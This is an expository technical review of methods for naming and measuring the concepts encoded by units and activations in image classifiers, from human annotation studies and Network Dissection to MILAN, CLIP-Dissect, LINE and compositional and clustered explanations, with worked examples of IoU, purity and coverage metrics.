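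People differ far more when nothing directs their attention. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), participants drew concept maps of an image collection. About 60% of the concepts came from only one participant, and none appeared in all 20 maps. The bird annotators looked at a highlighted region of an animal whose parts have familiar names, so their agreement may not carry over to more varied pictures.

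Experts also disagree about how to label groups of activations. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists independently labeled the cells of an activation atlas, a grid of synthetic pictures that each represent a set of similar activations. Their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it varied between tissue classes.

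Some disagreement is just error. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to select the pictures that contained a given concept. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If their errors were independent, two workers would agree on only 77% of pictures, even if they meant the same thing by "lizard".

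As a remedy, the researchers combine several answers with a prior estimate of how common the concept is. For a concept in 1% of pictures, two "yes" answers from such workers imply only a 31% probability that it is present, and three imply 75%. Better estimates of whether a concept is present don't settle what the concept should be. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that non-expert raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge.

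### Whether one X-feature carries one concept

If every X-feature stood for one concept, an annotator could name the five X-features of a species and skip the individual maps. The bird study tested this with *purity*, measured in both directions. Suppose two X-features have 60 named activations between them:

| | "Wing" | "Eye" | "Tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-feature 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| X-feature 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

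*Concept-to-feature purity* is the share of activations that have the most common X-feature for their concept. In this example, that includes 20 activations for "wing", 18 for "eye" and 5 for "tail", or 43 of 60 (72%). *Feature-to-concept purity* is the share of activations that have the most common concept for their X-feature. That includes 20 activations for the first X-feature and 18 for the second, or 38 of 60 (63%).

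In the study, concept-to-feature purity averaged between 0.59 and 0.90, depending on the species. Feature-to-concept purity was mostly lower, between 0.37 and 0.77. An X-feature was therefore more likely to be split among several concepts than a concept was among several X-features. The researchers expected this, because a species often had only two or three significant X-features but more concepts.

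Naming each X-feature after its most common concept would have been a poor shortcut. For the Common Tern, where feature-to-concept purity was 0.37, it would have put the wrong name on 63% of the named activations. Coverage would have looked higher, but only because the names would also have applied to maps that the annotators had left unnamed.

Purity also depends on how many groups and X-features there are. If every map were in its own group, concept-to-feature purity would be perfect, but the groups would explain nothing. The Northern Fulmar had the highest concept-to-feature purity, 0.90, but only 73 significant activations in 60 pictures. If one X-feature was significant in every picture, it supplied 60 of the 73 activations, and purity would be at least about 0.82 no matter how people grouped the maps.

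The annotators made little difference to this measure. Their average concept-to-feature purities were all between 0.65 and 0.67, while purity varied widely between species, so how neatly concepts line up with X-features seems to depend mainly on the network and the birds. The annotators' average feature-to-concept purities varied more, from 0.48 to 0.58, perhaps because some people divided the maps more finely.

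### Letting an algorithm form the groups

*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) uses an algorithm to group pictures that produce similar activations across an entire layer. The algorithm first summarises each channel across all positions in the picture, for instance by averaging. It then divides each unit's values by that unit's largest absolute value, so that units with a wide range do not dominate. Finally, it looks for clusters, each of which is called a *neural activation pattern*. A person looks at the pictures in each cluster to decide what they have in common.

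The clustering method, HDBSCAN, groups pictures in dense regions and does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It leaves pictures in sparse regions unclustered as noise, much as the bird annotators left some maps ungrouped, and its minimum cluster size of five is similar to their minimum of three. But HDBSCAN excludes pictures for a different reason. It drops a picture that has too few close neighbours, even if a person would recognise the cue at once, and it keeps a dense cluster that nobody can name. The share of pictures in clusters therefore does not measure the share that people can name.

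Technical choices, such as how to summarise each channel's activations, can change the groups. In an early layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, using each channel's maximum put pictures with artificial white backgrounds in the same pattern as other pictures with bright areas. Using the average produced three white-background patterns. Using the average and the standard deviation put most of the white-background pictures in a single pattern.

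The patterns found also depend on the pictures used. More pictures generally produced more patterns, and one pattern of night scenes appeared in a small classifier's training pictures but not in its test pictures. Bäuerle and colleagues count patterns, which does not measure coverage, and they say their method cannot provide a complete set of a network's concepts or a quantitative evaluation of it.

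In an informal test, eight machine learning practitioners gave similar titles to selected patterns, such as "winged animals" and "animals that can fly". Their task was easier than the bird annotators' because the algorithm had already formed the groups. The method also assigns each whole picture to at most one pattern per layer, and the viewer has to guess which of the picture's features put it there. In the bird study, a photograph with three significant activation maps could receive three names.

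Sparse autoencoders can learn different concepts when only the random numbers that start the training change. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders three times each on activations from CLIP ViT-B/16, a widely used image model. They paired components across runs with the same kind of one-to-one matching as in the bird study. Of 12,288 components in a standard autoencoder, about 4,000 had close counterparts in the other runs. A new method, which finds the best short list of components separately for each activation, raised this to about 9,000.

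The two methods also divided concepts differently. One "beer bottle" component in the standard autoencoder was similar to five components in the new one, which responded to narrower features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The "wing" and "open wing" problem therefore also occurs when no people are involved.

Agreement between runs seems to indicate how accurate the learned components are. In artificial data with known components, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how consistent the learned components were across runs and how well they matched the true ones. However, the data were designed to fit the autoencoder's assumptions, and an algorithm could still make the same mistake every time.

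*Human-in-The-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches. A person labels a small number of examples, and the system uses those labels to train a program that extracts the concept from other images. Because the program can search a much larger collection, it might help with the rare cues that bird annotators could not group, though it would still be extending one person's idea of the concept.

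### Asking a crowd to label the regions

More people can also supply more names. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) made heatmaps of the pixels that most affected a classifier's prediction and sent each set of ten pictures to three online workers. The workers drew a box around each bright region and typed an object and its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue" on an ambulance. A program then corrected spellings and merged similar words, and statistical tests identified the concepts associated with each predicted class.

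Few crowd workers labelled all the bright regions alone, but several workers together did. In the bird study, pooling all five annotators barely raised coverage. Pooling probably helped more with the crowd workers because many of them missed regions that someone else could label, whereas the bird annotators passed over the same confusing maps. The crowd workers who finished fastest usually labelled only one or two simple regions per picture.

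The interface also required at least one labelled box in every picture, so partial coverage, as the bird study defines it, is 100% by design. Workers had to type something even when they saw nothing meaningful in a heatmap, so the method lacks the record of unnamed activations that made the bird study useful.

Balayn and colleagues served as trained annotators and checked the crowd's concepts against their own on a classifier of lobsters, sharks and tench. At the finest level of detail, 48% of the crowd's concepts matched the researchers' concepts, and the crowd found 61% of the concepts on the researchers' list. When the researchers merged their concepts into very broad ones, the crowd found all of them.

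Much of the gap came from differences in vocabulary. Crowd workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the trained annotators wrote "shellfish", and they distinguished the caudal and dorsal fins of sharks, which the trained annotators just called "fin". Automatically merging words caused other errors, such as a cluster that grouped a lobster's antenna with terms for network infrastructure.

With only 200 to 300 pictures, the method recovered nearly all the more strongly associated concepts that it found with 400. That is enough to list the main cues behind a classifier's decisions, but the list does not show how many individual activations have names. The heatmaps explain the prediction as a whole, so they do not link a labelled region to any particular unit.

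### Taking names from a fixed list of parts

Using the same list of words removes disagreement over wording. Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Beyond Local Explanations*, took names from existing annotations of 150 objects and parts in photographs of scenes. For birds and cars, they labelled parts in 15% of the pictures by hand, and a program transferred the labels to similar regions in the rest. The bird list included "head", "wings", "beak" and "background".

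To explain a prediction, their method uses only the labelled picture and the classifier's scores, not its activations. It blurs different parts of the picture and searches for the smallest sets of parts that, left unblurred, keep the classifier's score at 95% or more of the original. For example, "head" and "wings" together might be enough. It then collects these sets from the training pictures as rules for each class. A rule covers a test picture if it matches one of that picture's smallest sets.

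Across three classifiers, average coverage was 57 to 59% for birds, 97 to 99% for cars and 49 to 54% for scenes. The bird figure is just below the bird study's 60 to 80% and comes from the same photo collection, but the two studies measure different things. Every region in the 2025 study has a name, even if it is only "background", so a picture is uncovered when the rules don't include its combination of parts, rather than when someone fails to recognise a part. Vasu and colleagues suggest that coverage is highest for cars because their parts are rigid and look similar across pictures.

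A fixed list makes studies easier to repeat and compare, but it misses concepts that are not on it. An annotator in the bird study could create a group for red crowns. With this list, the same region is labelled "head", and the picture can count as fully explained even though the label omits the colour that identifies the species.

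## Network Dissection: counting the units that match a labelled concept

A longer list of names lets an explanation keep more detail, but a computer then needs an exact rule for deciding when a name fits. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provided a list of 1,197 labelled concepts and a rule for matching units to them, then counted the units in a layer that matched one. Coverage here is the share of units that match a concept, whereas the bird study counted activation maps and pictures.

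### From activation maps to detectors

The labelled pictures come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Its concepts are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

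The procedure for one unit has four steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every place in every picture. With about 60,000 pictures and a 7 × 7 map, about 15,000 of the 2.9 million values pass.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and keep the region above that value. This region is the unit's *mask*.
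4. Compare the mask with the labelled region of each concept. If the best score is above 0.04, the unit is a *detector* for that concept.

The score is *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the Jaccard index applied to pixels: those in both regions divided by those in at least one, each totalled over many pictures. Suppose a unit has these overlaps with "wheel":

| Picture | Pixels in mask | Pixels labelled "wheel" | Pixels in both |
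|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Cat | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 110 | 20 |

The two regions together cover 60 + 110 − 20 = 150 pixels, so the IoU is 20/150, or 0.13. Only pictures with part labels count, and the cat picture is included because it has labels for other parts, such as "leg". This unit easily qualifies as a wheel detector, although it missed the bicycle's wheels and two thirds of its mask lies on other things.

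If a unit matches several concepts, Bau and colleagues label it with only the best match. They then count *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts assigned to the units in a layer. Twenty units labelled "dog" add only one to this number.

The 0.5% rule counts an activation as significant if it is high for its own unit, whereas the bird study required it to contribute to the class score. Every unit therefore has the same share of significant activations, whether or not it affects any prediction. A match is evidence that a name fits a unit, but not that the unit contributes to a score.

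### How many units matched

Among the networks that Bau and colleagues tested, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, added DenseNet, which came second. Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units puts VGG first. The researchers acknowledge that large layers have an advantage in the raw count. When they tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the number of unique detectors rose a lot while accuracy hardly changed.

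Both papers show these counts as bar charts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reports that in ResNet, about a quarter of Broden's concepts, or roughly 300, match at least one unit, and as many as 37 units match "airplane". Freiesleben also writes that only a small fraction of the units match any concept, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units. If most of the 300 concepts match many units each, as Freiesleben reports, the matched units should make up a sizeable share of the layer, unless some units are counted under several concepts.

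Human raters evaluated Network Dissection's labels for an AlexNet that classifies scenes. Some raters wrote phrases describing the image patches that activated each unit most, and other raters decided whether the phrases were valid. For the units with valid phrases, raters then judged whether Network Dissection's label described most of the patches.

| Layer | Units that people could describe | Labels accepted for those units | Accepted labels as a share of all units |
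|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 54% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It is a rough estimate of coverage as judged by people, and it could be slightly low because nobody rated the labels of units that people could not describe.

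A different test gave a far lower figure for the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) generated artificial pictures that strongly activate each unit and asked people whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the units, compared with the 76% counted as interpretable in the same layer of the same type of network. The two results do not contradict each other, because this test did not count colours and textures, and artificial pictures are harder to recognise than photographs.

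Coverage also depends on the choice to label units individually. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, but when Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above on the mixtures, accuracy was 51.7%, nearly the same as the 51.9% for the original units.

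### Changing the activation threshold changes the names

Zhou and colleagues tested activation thresholds that kept the top 0.25% to 4% of each unit's values. Below 0.5%, they found fewer objects because the masks were too small to match some of them. Above 0.5%, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at 0.5%, but both matched "brown" at a looser threshold.

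Some of this follows from the arithmetic of IoU. If a colour covers 10% of all pixels and a mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even if the whole mask has that colour. If the mask covers 4%, the limit rises to 0.40. Looser thresholds produce larger masks, so a concept that covers a large area can become a unit's best match.

Network Dissection used 0.5% to find specific concepts, which is reasonable. But both names for the horse unit are partly right, because it activates most strongly on horses and more weakly on brown things in general. A single label cannot express this, although later methods can combine several labels in a logical formula. Changing the threshold here can change the names of the matched units without changing their number, whereas loosening the significance threshold in the bird study would add activations to the denominator.

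### Whether 0.04 is too low

Freiesleben objects that an IoU threshold of 0.04 is "surprisingly low" and that the researchers do not explain why they chose it. Even the best of their example units reach an IoU of only about 0.30.

The meaning of a score of 0.04 depends on the relative sizes of the mask and the labelled region. If they have equal areas, a unit passes with only 8% of its mask on the concept, and a score of 0.30 requires 46%. A unit also scores 0.04 if its entire mask lies inside a labelled region 25 times as large. The score therefore does not distinguish a unit that mostly responds to other things from one that responds only to the concept but misses most of it.

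The threshold filters out many accidental matches. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a label covers 5% and their positions are unrelated, the expected IoU is about 0.0046, roughly a ninth of the 0.04 threshold. Some accidental scores will be higher because each unit is compared with 1,197 concepts. But the random mixtures of AlexNet's units were compared with the same concepts and produced 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units. So an IoU of 0.04 seems high enough to show that a unit has something to do with a concept, but much too low to show that the concept describes the unit well.

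Bau and colleagues respond that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. That supports their claim that ResNet has more detectors than AlexNet. It doesn't establish what share of ResNet's units match a labelled concept, because that share changes with the threshold.

Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, also regard the comparison between models, not the totals, as the result. They applied the 0.5% and 0.04 rules to chest X-rays with 14 medical concepts and found 65 detectors in one model and 100 in a second, whose training gave more weight to rare diseases. They calculated IoU only on pictures that contain the concept, so a unit's activity on other pictures doesn't lower its score. This makes the 0.04 rule slightly more lenient in their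 study. In the wheel example, leaving out the cat would raise the score from 0.13 to 0.15.

A stable order for whole networks does not guarantee a stable order for each concept. Gale and colleagues list the IoU scores of all the units that Network Dissection matched with "bus" in one layer of each of three networks. Counting them at two thresholds gives different answers:

| Network and training pictures | Bus units at 0.04 | Bus units at 0.10 |
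|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 8 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 7 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.04, the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet has the most units that match the concept "bus", but at 0.10 it has half as many as the GoogLeNet trained on scenes.

### Bus detectors that respond to other things

Gale and colleagues also tested these units on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. They counted any activation above zero, which is a very low threshold. Nearly all the bus pictures activated the units, but so did between 22% and 97% of the other pictures, depending on the unit. The average activation was always higher for the bus pictures.

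The strongest activations are a fairer test, because Network Dissection uses only those. For the best unit, 58 of the 100 pictures that activated it most were labelled as buses, almost 200 times what chance would produce. For several units none were, including the one with the highest IoU in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Some of the other pictures may have had a bus in the background, because ImageNet labels only one main object per picture. These units carry information about buses, but someone who wrote "bus" in an explanation every time one of them was active would usually be wrong.

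Freiesleben adds that a unit that matches a concept should play that concept's role in the prediction. If a network stores "airplane" in certain units, removing them should ruin its ability to recognise airplanes. In a follow-up study by members of the same group, removing units lowered accuracy on the most affected classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Other units can probably perform much of the same function.

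### What an unmatched unit can mean

A unit that matches no concept in Broden may still respond to something people can name. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a missing concept. The simplest remedy is to add more labelled concepts to the dataset.

Other units respond to something narrower than any label. If a unit responds only to the legs of wooden stools, its mask may lie entirely inside regions labelled "chair" but cover so little of them that the IoU is below 0.04. A researcher could find such units by measuring what share of each mask lies inside a label, which IoU does not show separately.

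A concept may also be spread over several units, none of which matches it alone. The random mixtures are an extreme case, because they keep everything the original units represented but spread it across all 256 units. Finding such concepts requires searching through combinations of units, and a longer list of concepts would not help. For small objects, a match may also be missed because the enlarged activation map is a few pixels out of place.

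Finally, the unit may not represent any concept that people have. Raters failed to describe 62 of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, but they saw only the patches that activated each unit most, so those units may still have a describable role. Zhou and colleagues do not estimate how common each explanation is. In the first layer, the word list seems to be a large part of the problem, because raters accepted 82% of the phrases that people had written for the describable units but only 37% of Network Dissection's labels.

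### Naming units without a fixed list

MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing a label. Its training data are descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people per unit. For a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 pictures that activate it most, marks the active regions and looks for the phrase with the highest value of

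log p(phrase | regions) − 0.2 × log p(phrase)

The first term is high if people would probably use the phrase for these regions. The second raises the score of phrases that people rarely use for other units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001. "Animals" is the more likely caption, but "grass near animals" has the higher score, −1.43 compared with −1.70.

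MILAN's phrases agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did, scoring 0.38 against 0.24 on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The phrases can also help people change a network. In a classifier trained on pictures with class names written in the corner, MILAN's phrases identified 300 units that responded to text. Removing 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on pictures with misleading text. But MILAN described a unit that responds partly to brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and a unit for crowds as "athletes". *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for such descriptions, notes that the need for human-written training data limits MILAN on other kinds of tasks.

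*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no human descriptions because it uses CLIP, which can score how well any text fits any picture. It scores 20,000 common English words against a large set of unlabelled pictures and averages each unit's activation map into one number per picture. It then names the unit with the word that best fits the pictures where this number is highest. Averaging discards where in the picture the unit was active, so the method has more trouble with simple local patterns.

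The definition of "best fits" strongly affects how many units get the right name. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the right name is the class. With the same units, pictures and list of 1,000 class names, their preferred formula found the right name for 95% of the units, while cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, found it for 16%. Units inside a network have no official names to check against, but in a sample of 500, the chosen words were a good match for 65.5%.

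Even a 20,000-word vocabulary can miss the best name for a unit. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest new names. The model is given a list of concepts with the unit's average activation for each, and proposes another concept that might score higher. An image generator makes five pictures of that concept, and the researchers measure the unit's response to them and add the result to the list. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept based on the top three. One unit's list started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and led to "weightlifting". On average, a newly proposed name beat the starting vocabulary of ImageNet classes for 25% of units.

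On the CoSy benchmark, pictures of LINE's concepts activated the unit more than control pictures did 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect. LINE has an advantage on this test because it uses the same image generator as the benchmark. Its scores fell with a different generator but stayed above those of the other methods. LINE also depends on models trained on the subject, so it may not work for some medical and satellite images.

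Unlike Network Dissection, these methods give every unit a name, even when the best candidate is poor. Coverage is therefore 100% unless someone sets a match threshold or checks the names by hand. The 65.5% from CLIP-Dissect comes from such a check, so about a third of the units had a name that did not fit well.

A single phrase is also a poor description of a unit that responds to several unrelated things. MILAN's description of a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes covered only the dog faces, and LINE may keep refining one meaning and never find another. All three methods also choose names that fit a unit's strong activations, which may carry only part of its effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a separate model to score how well each name fits every picture in a dataset, then compared those scores with the unit's activations. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE and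 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect, where 1 would be perfect. Rare concepts and errors in the separate model lower both figures, but the figures are still very low for names that fit the strongest activations so well.

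## Explaining weak and middling activations as well as strong ones

Researchers have tried to describe more of a unit's activity by replacing its single name with a more detailed description, and by describing weaker activations separately from strong ones. Both changes raise the usual scores, but part of the increase doesn't come from better explanations.

### From a label to a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes each unit with a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which marks the pixels in a labelled picture that show water or a river, except the blue ones. The method calculates the IoU between the marked region and the unit's mask, which covers the top 0.5% of its activations, as in Network Dissection.

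With 1,105 concepts, there are far too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas use *beam search*. A program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It extends each of these by one concept in every possible way, scores the results and keeps the ten best again, repeating this step until the formulas reach a chosen length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labels one of these units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula, which lists pitches, courts and stadiums but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. A person reading the formula could reasonably rename the unit "sports field".

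Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand. For 50 of them, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. For another 28, the words looked unrelated but the pictures shared a visible pattern. For example, "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" described a unit that responded to vertical rails, which have no label in the dataset. Ten units responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 40 units, or 31%, responded to at least some unrelated things, which makes them *polysemantic*.

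A unit's formula therefore doesn't always name what the unit detects. Someone who read only the words in the formulas would probably have counted the 28 units with a shared visual pattern as polysemantic too. Mu and Andreas add that "considerable unexplained behavior" remains, which could come from noise, unit errors or concepts missing from the dataset.

### Why longer formulas score higher

A limit of ten concepts still allows formulas with only one, so raising the limit cannot lower the best available IoU. It is also easy for an extra concept to improve the score. Suppose a formula's region and the unit's mask share I pixels and together cover U pixels, so the IoU is I/U. Adding a concept with OR brings in a new pixels that lie inside the mask and e new pixels that lie outside it:

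new IoU = (I + a) / (U + e)

The new score is higher than I/U whenever a/e is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.05, a new concept raises the score if it adds more than one pixel inside the mask for every 20 outside it, so the score can rise even when about 95% of the added region is outside the mask.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of the units in a ResNet-18. They proposed a different measure, *detection accuracy*, which takes the pictures that contain what the formula describes and measures the share in which the unit is active on the described region. The single concept scored better on this measure for 56% of units, and the formula for 43%.

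Detection accuracy has its own bias toward short formulas, because each concept added with OR usually adds pictures in which the unit has to be active. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose among the best formulas, 438 of the 512 units got a single concept, and the scores became less closely related to the classifier's accuracy. It worked better as a rule for when to stop adding concepts. Under that rule, 245 units kept a single concept, and the researchers judged that for 179 of them this concept summed up the longer formula.

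### Five ranges for each unit

Longer formulas still leave out 99.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) give a reason to look at these. Using artificial data, they found associations in the middling activations of a classifier's output units that the strongest activations did not reveal. These associations can point to misleading cues, such as the feeders that often appear with hummingbirds.

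La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe the whole range of non-zero activations. Their procedure for one unit has four steps:

1. Collect the unit's non-zero activations over all the labelled pictures.
2. Divide them into five groups with K-means, a standard method that keeps the values in each group close to the group's average.
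3. Treat each group as a range, from its lowest value to its highest, and mark the pixels where the activation falls within it.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with those pixels.

Each unit therefore gets five formulas, one for each activation range from weakest (range 1) to strongest (range 5). K-means is meant to keep activations with the same meaning together, which splitting them into equal percentiles might not do. The researchers chose five ranges because using more mostly produced repeated labels.

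Running the original search five times would have taken more than five hours per unit. La Rosa and colleagues added a shortcut that estimates the highest IoU each candidate formula could have and skips those that cannot be the best match. In a test on 100 units, this cut the number of formulas that needed an exact score from about 40,000 to 129 per unit, and a search took less than two minutes.

### Four measures of the same overlap

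Because IoU rises with formula length, La Rosa and colleagues also report several other measures. Let M be the set of pixels where the activation falls within the range, and S the set of pixels that the formula describes. Vertical bars give the number of pixels in a set.

*Activation coverage* is the share of the range's pixels that the formula describes:

activation coverage = |M ∩ S| / |M|

*Detection accuracy* is the share of the described pixels where the activation falls within the range:

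detection accuracy = |M ∩ S| / |S|

The other two measures count pictures. *Explanation coverage* starts from the pictures in which the range occurs, and *sample coverage* from those that contain what the formula describes:

explanation coverage = (pictures where M and S overlap) / (pictures where M is not empty)

sample coverage = (pictures where M and S overlap) / (pictures where S is not empty)

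Makinwa and colleagues had counted pictures in their version of detection accuracy, so their measure corresponds to what the 2023 paper calls sample coverage.

Suppose the formula for one range is simply "road", and there are five pictures:

| Picture | Pixels in range (M) | Pixels of road (S) | Pixels in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Bridge | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Car park | 0 | 100 | 0 |
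| Kitchen | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 200 | 20 |

Activation coverage is 20/50, or 0.40, and detection accuracy is 20/200, or 0.10. The two regions overlap in two pictures. The range occurs in four pictures, so explanation coverage is 2/4, or 0.50. Road appears in three, so sample coverage is 2/3, or 0.67. The IoU is 20/230, or 0.09.

Activation coverage is the closest of these measures to the bird study's definition of coverage, but it counts pixels instead of activation maps. It also has no match threshold, so any overlap adds to the total, even if the formula matches poorly.

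### Results on ResNet-18

La Rosa and colleagues used the same kind of scene classifier as Mu and Andreas. The last column gives the share of units, in a random sample of 128, whose formula for that range was a "default" label.

| Method or range | Activation coverage | Explanation coverage | Sample coverage | Detection accuracy | Default labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.15 | |
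| Compositional Explanations | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.18 | |
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Mean of the five ranges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.20 | |

Formulas barely increased coverage of the strongest activations. Compared with Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08 but activation coverage only from 0.14 to 0.15. On average, about 85% of the area where a unit was most active still lay outside the region its formula described.

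Coverage was highest where the activations were weakest, and the formulas there meant very little, so the mean of 0.37 for the five ranges makes the improvement look larger than it is.

### Labels that untrained networks also receive

Many formulas for the two weakest ranges were combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or of colours and very common things such as sky. The same few formulas recurred across many units. To test whether these formulas reflected anything the units had learned, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks. All five ranges in those networks received labels of this kind. The researchers call these *default labels*, because the search returns them when the activations are random, and call a range with such a label *unspecialised*.

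The search chooses these labels because IoU favours large regions when there is no pattern to detect. Suppose a range covers 30% of all pixels, scattered at random. A formula that describes 10% of the pixels will match 3% of them by chance, for an IoU of 3/37, or 0.08. A formula that describes 50% will match 15%, for an IoU of 15/65, or 0.23. The search therefore picks the formula that covers the most pixels, which with three concepts is often a combination of common colours.

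Activation coverage rewards large regions in the same way. If the activations have nothing to do with the formula, coverage equals the share of all pixels that the formula describes. A formula that describes 54% of the pixels would therefore have a coverage of 0.54 on a random range.

By contrast, the low coverage of the strongest activations is far above chance. A formula unrelated to the unit would have a detection accuracy of about 0.005 on the top 0.5% of activations. Compositional Explanations averaged 0.18, which is 36 times as high, and activation coverage exceeds its own chance level by the same factor. A coverage of 0.15 in the strongest activations is therefore much better evidence that a unit responds to a concept than a coverage of 0.54 in the weakest.

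A rough correction is to treat default labels as no label. This would lower the mean for the five ranges from 0.37 to about 0.23, assuming default labels have about the same coverage as the other labels in their range. The mean also gives each range equal weight, regardless of how many activations it contains. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that future work could weight the ranges.

A second network shows that default labels go with activations near zero, even when those are not the lowest. The ResNet-18 layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its lowest non-zero activations are close to zero. In a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU, activations can be negative, and those closest to zero fall in the middle range. In this layer, 95% of the middle ranges were unspecialised, compared with 5% of the lowest and 5% of the highest. As in ResNet-18, activation coverage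 was highest where the labels were least informative, at 0.55 in the middle compared with 0.35 and 0.28 at the two ends.

An unspecialised range may still be useful to the classifier, since hiding even the weakest activations changed some predictions. The default label shows only that no short formula built from this list of concepts described the range better than it would describe noise.

### How a unit's description changes with strength

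In layers with a ReLU, the formulas usually become more specific as activations get stronger, which La Rosa and colleagues call *progressive specialisation*. Weak activations match general concepts such as "building" and "sky", while strong ones match more complex objects. One unit responded to streets in several activation ranges, but the settings were more specific in the higher ranges. In many pictures, the weaker activations surrounded the object that produced the strongest ones.

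Some of that surrounding pattern could come from the method. The activation map is very coarse, and smoothly enlarging it to the picture's size puts a band of middling values around every strong patch. Those values would match whatever surrounds the object, even if the unit did not respond to the surroundings.

Concept size may also explain the change from general to specific labels, since wider activation ranges favour concepts that cover large areas, as in Network Dissection. La Rosa and colleagues argue that size cannot be the whole explanation. When they took equally large shares of activations from the top and bottom of a unit's values, the mix of colours, objects and scenes in the labels differed. They also note that colours and objects cover similar areas on average but are affected in opposite ways when the range widens.

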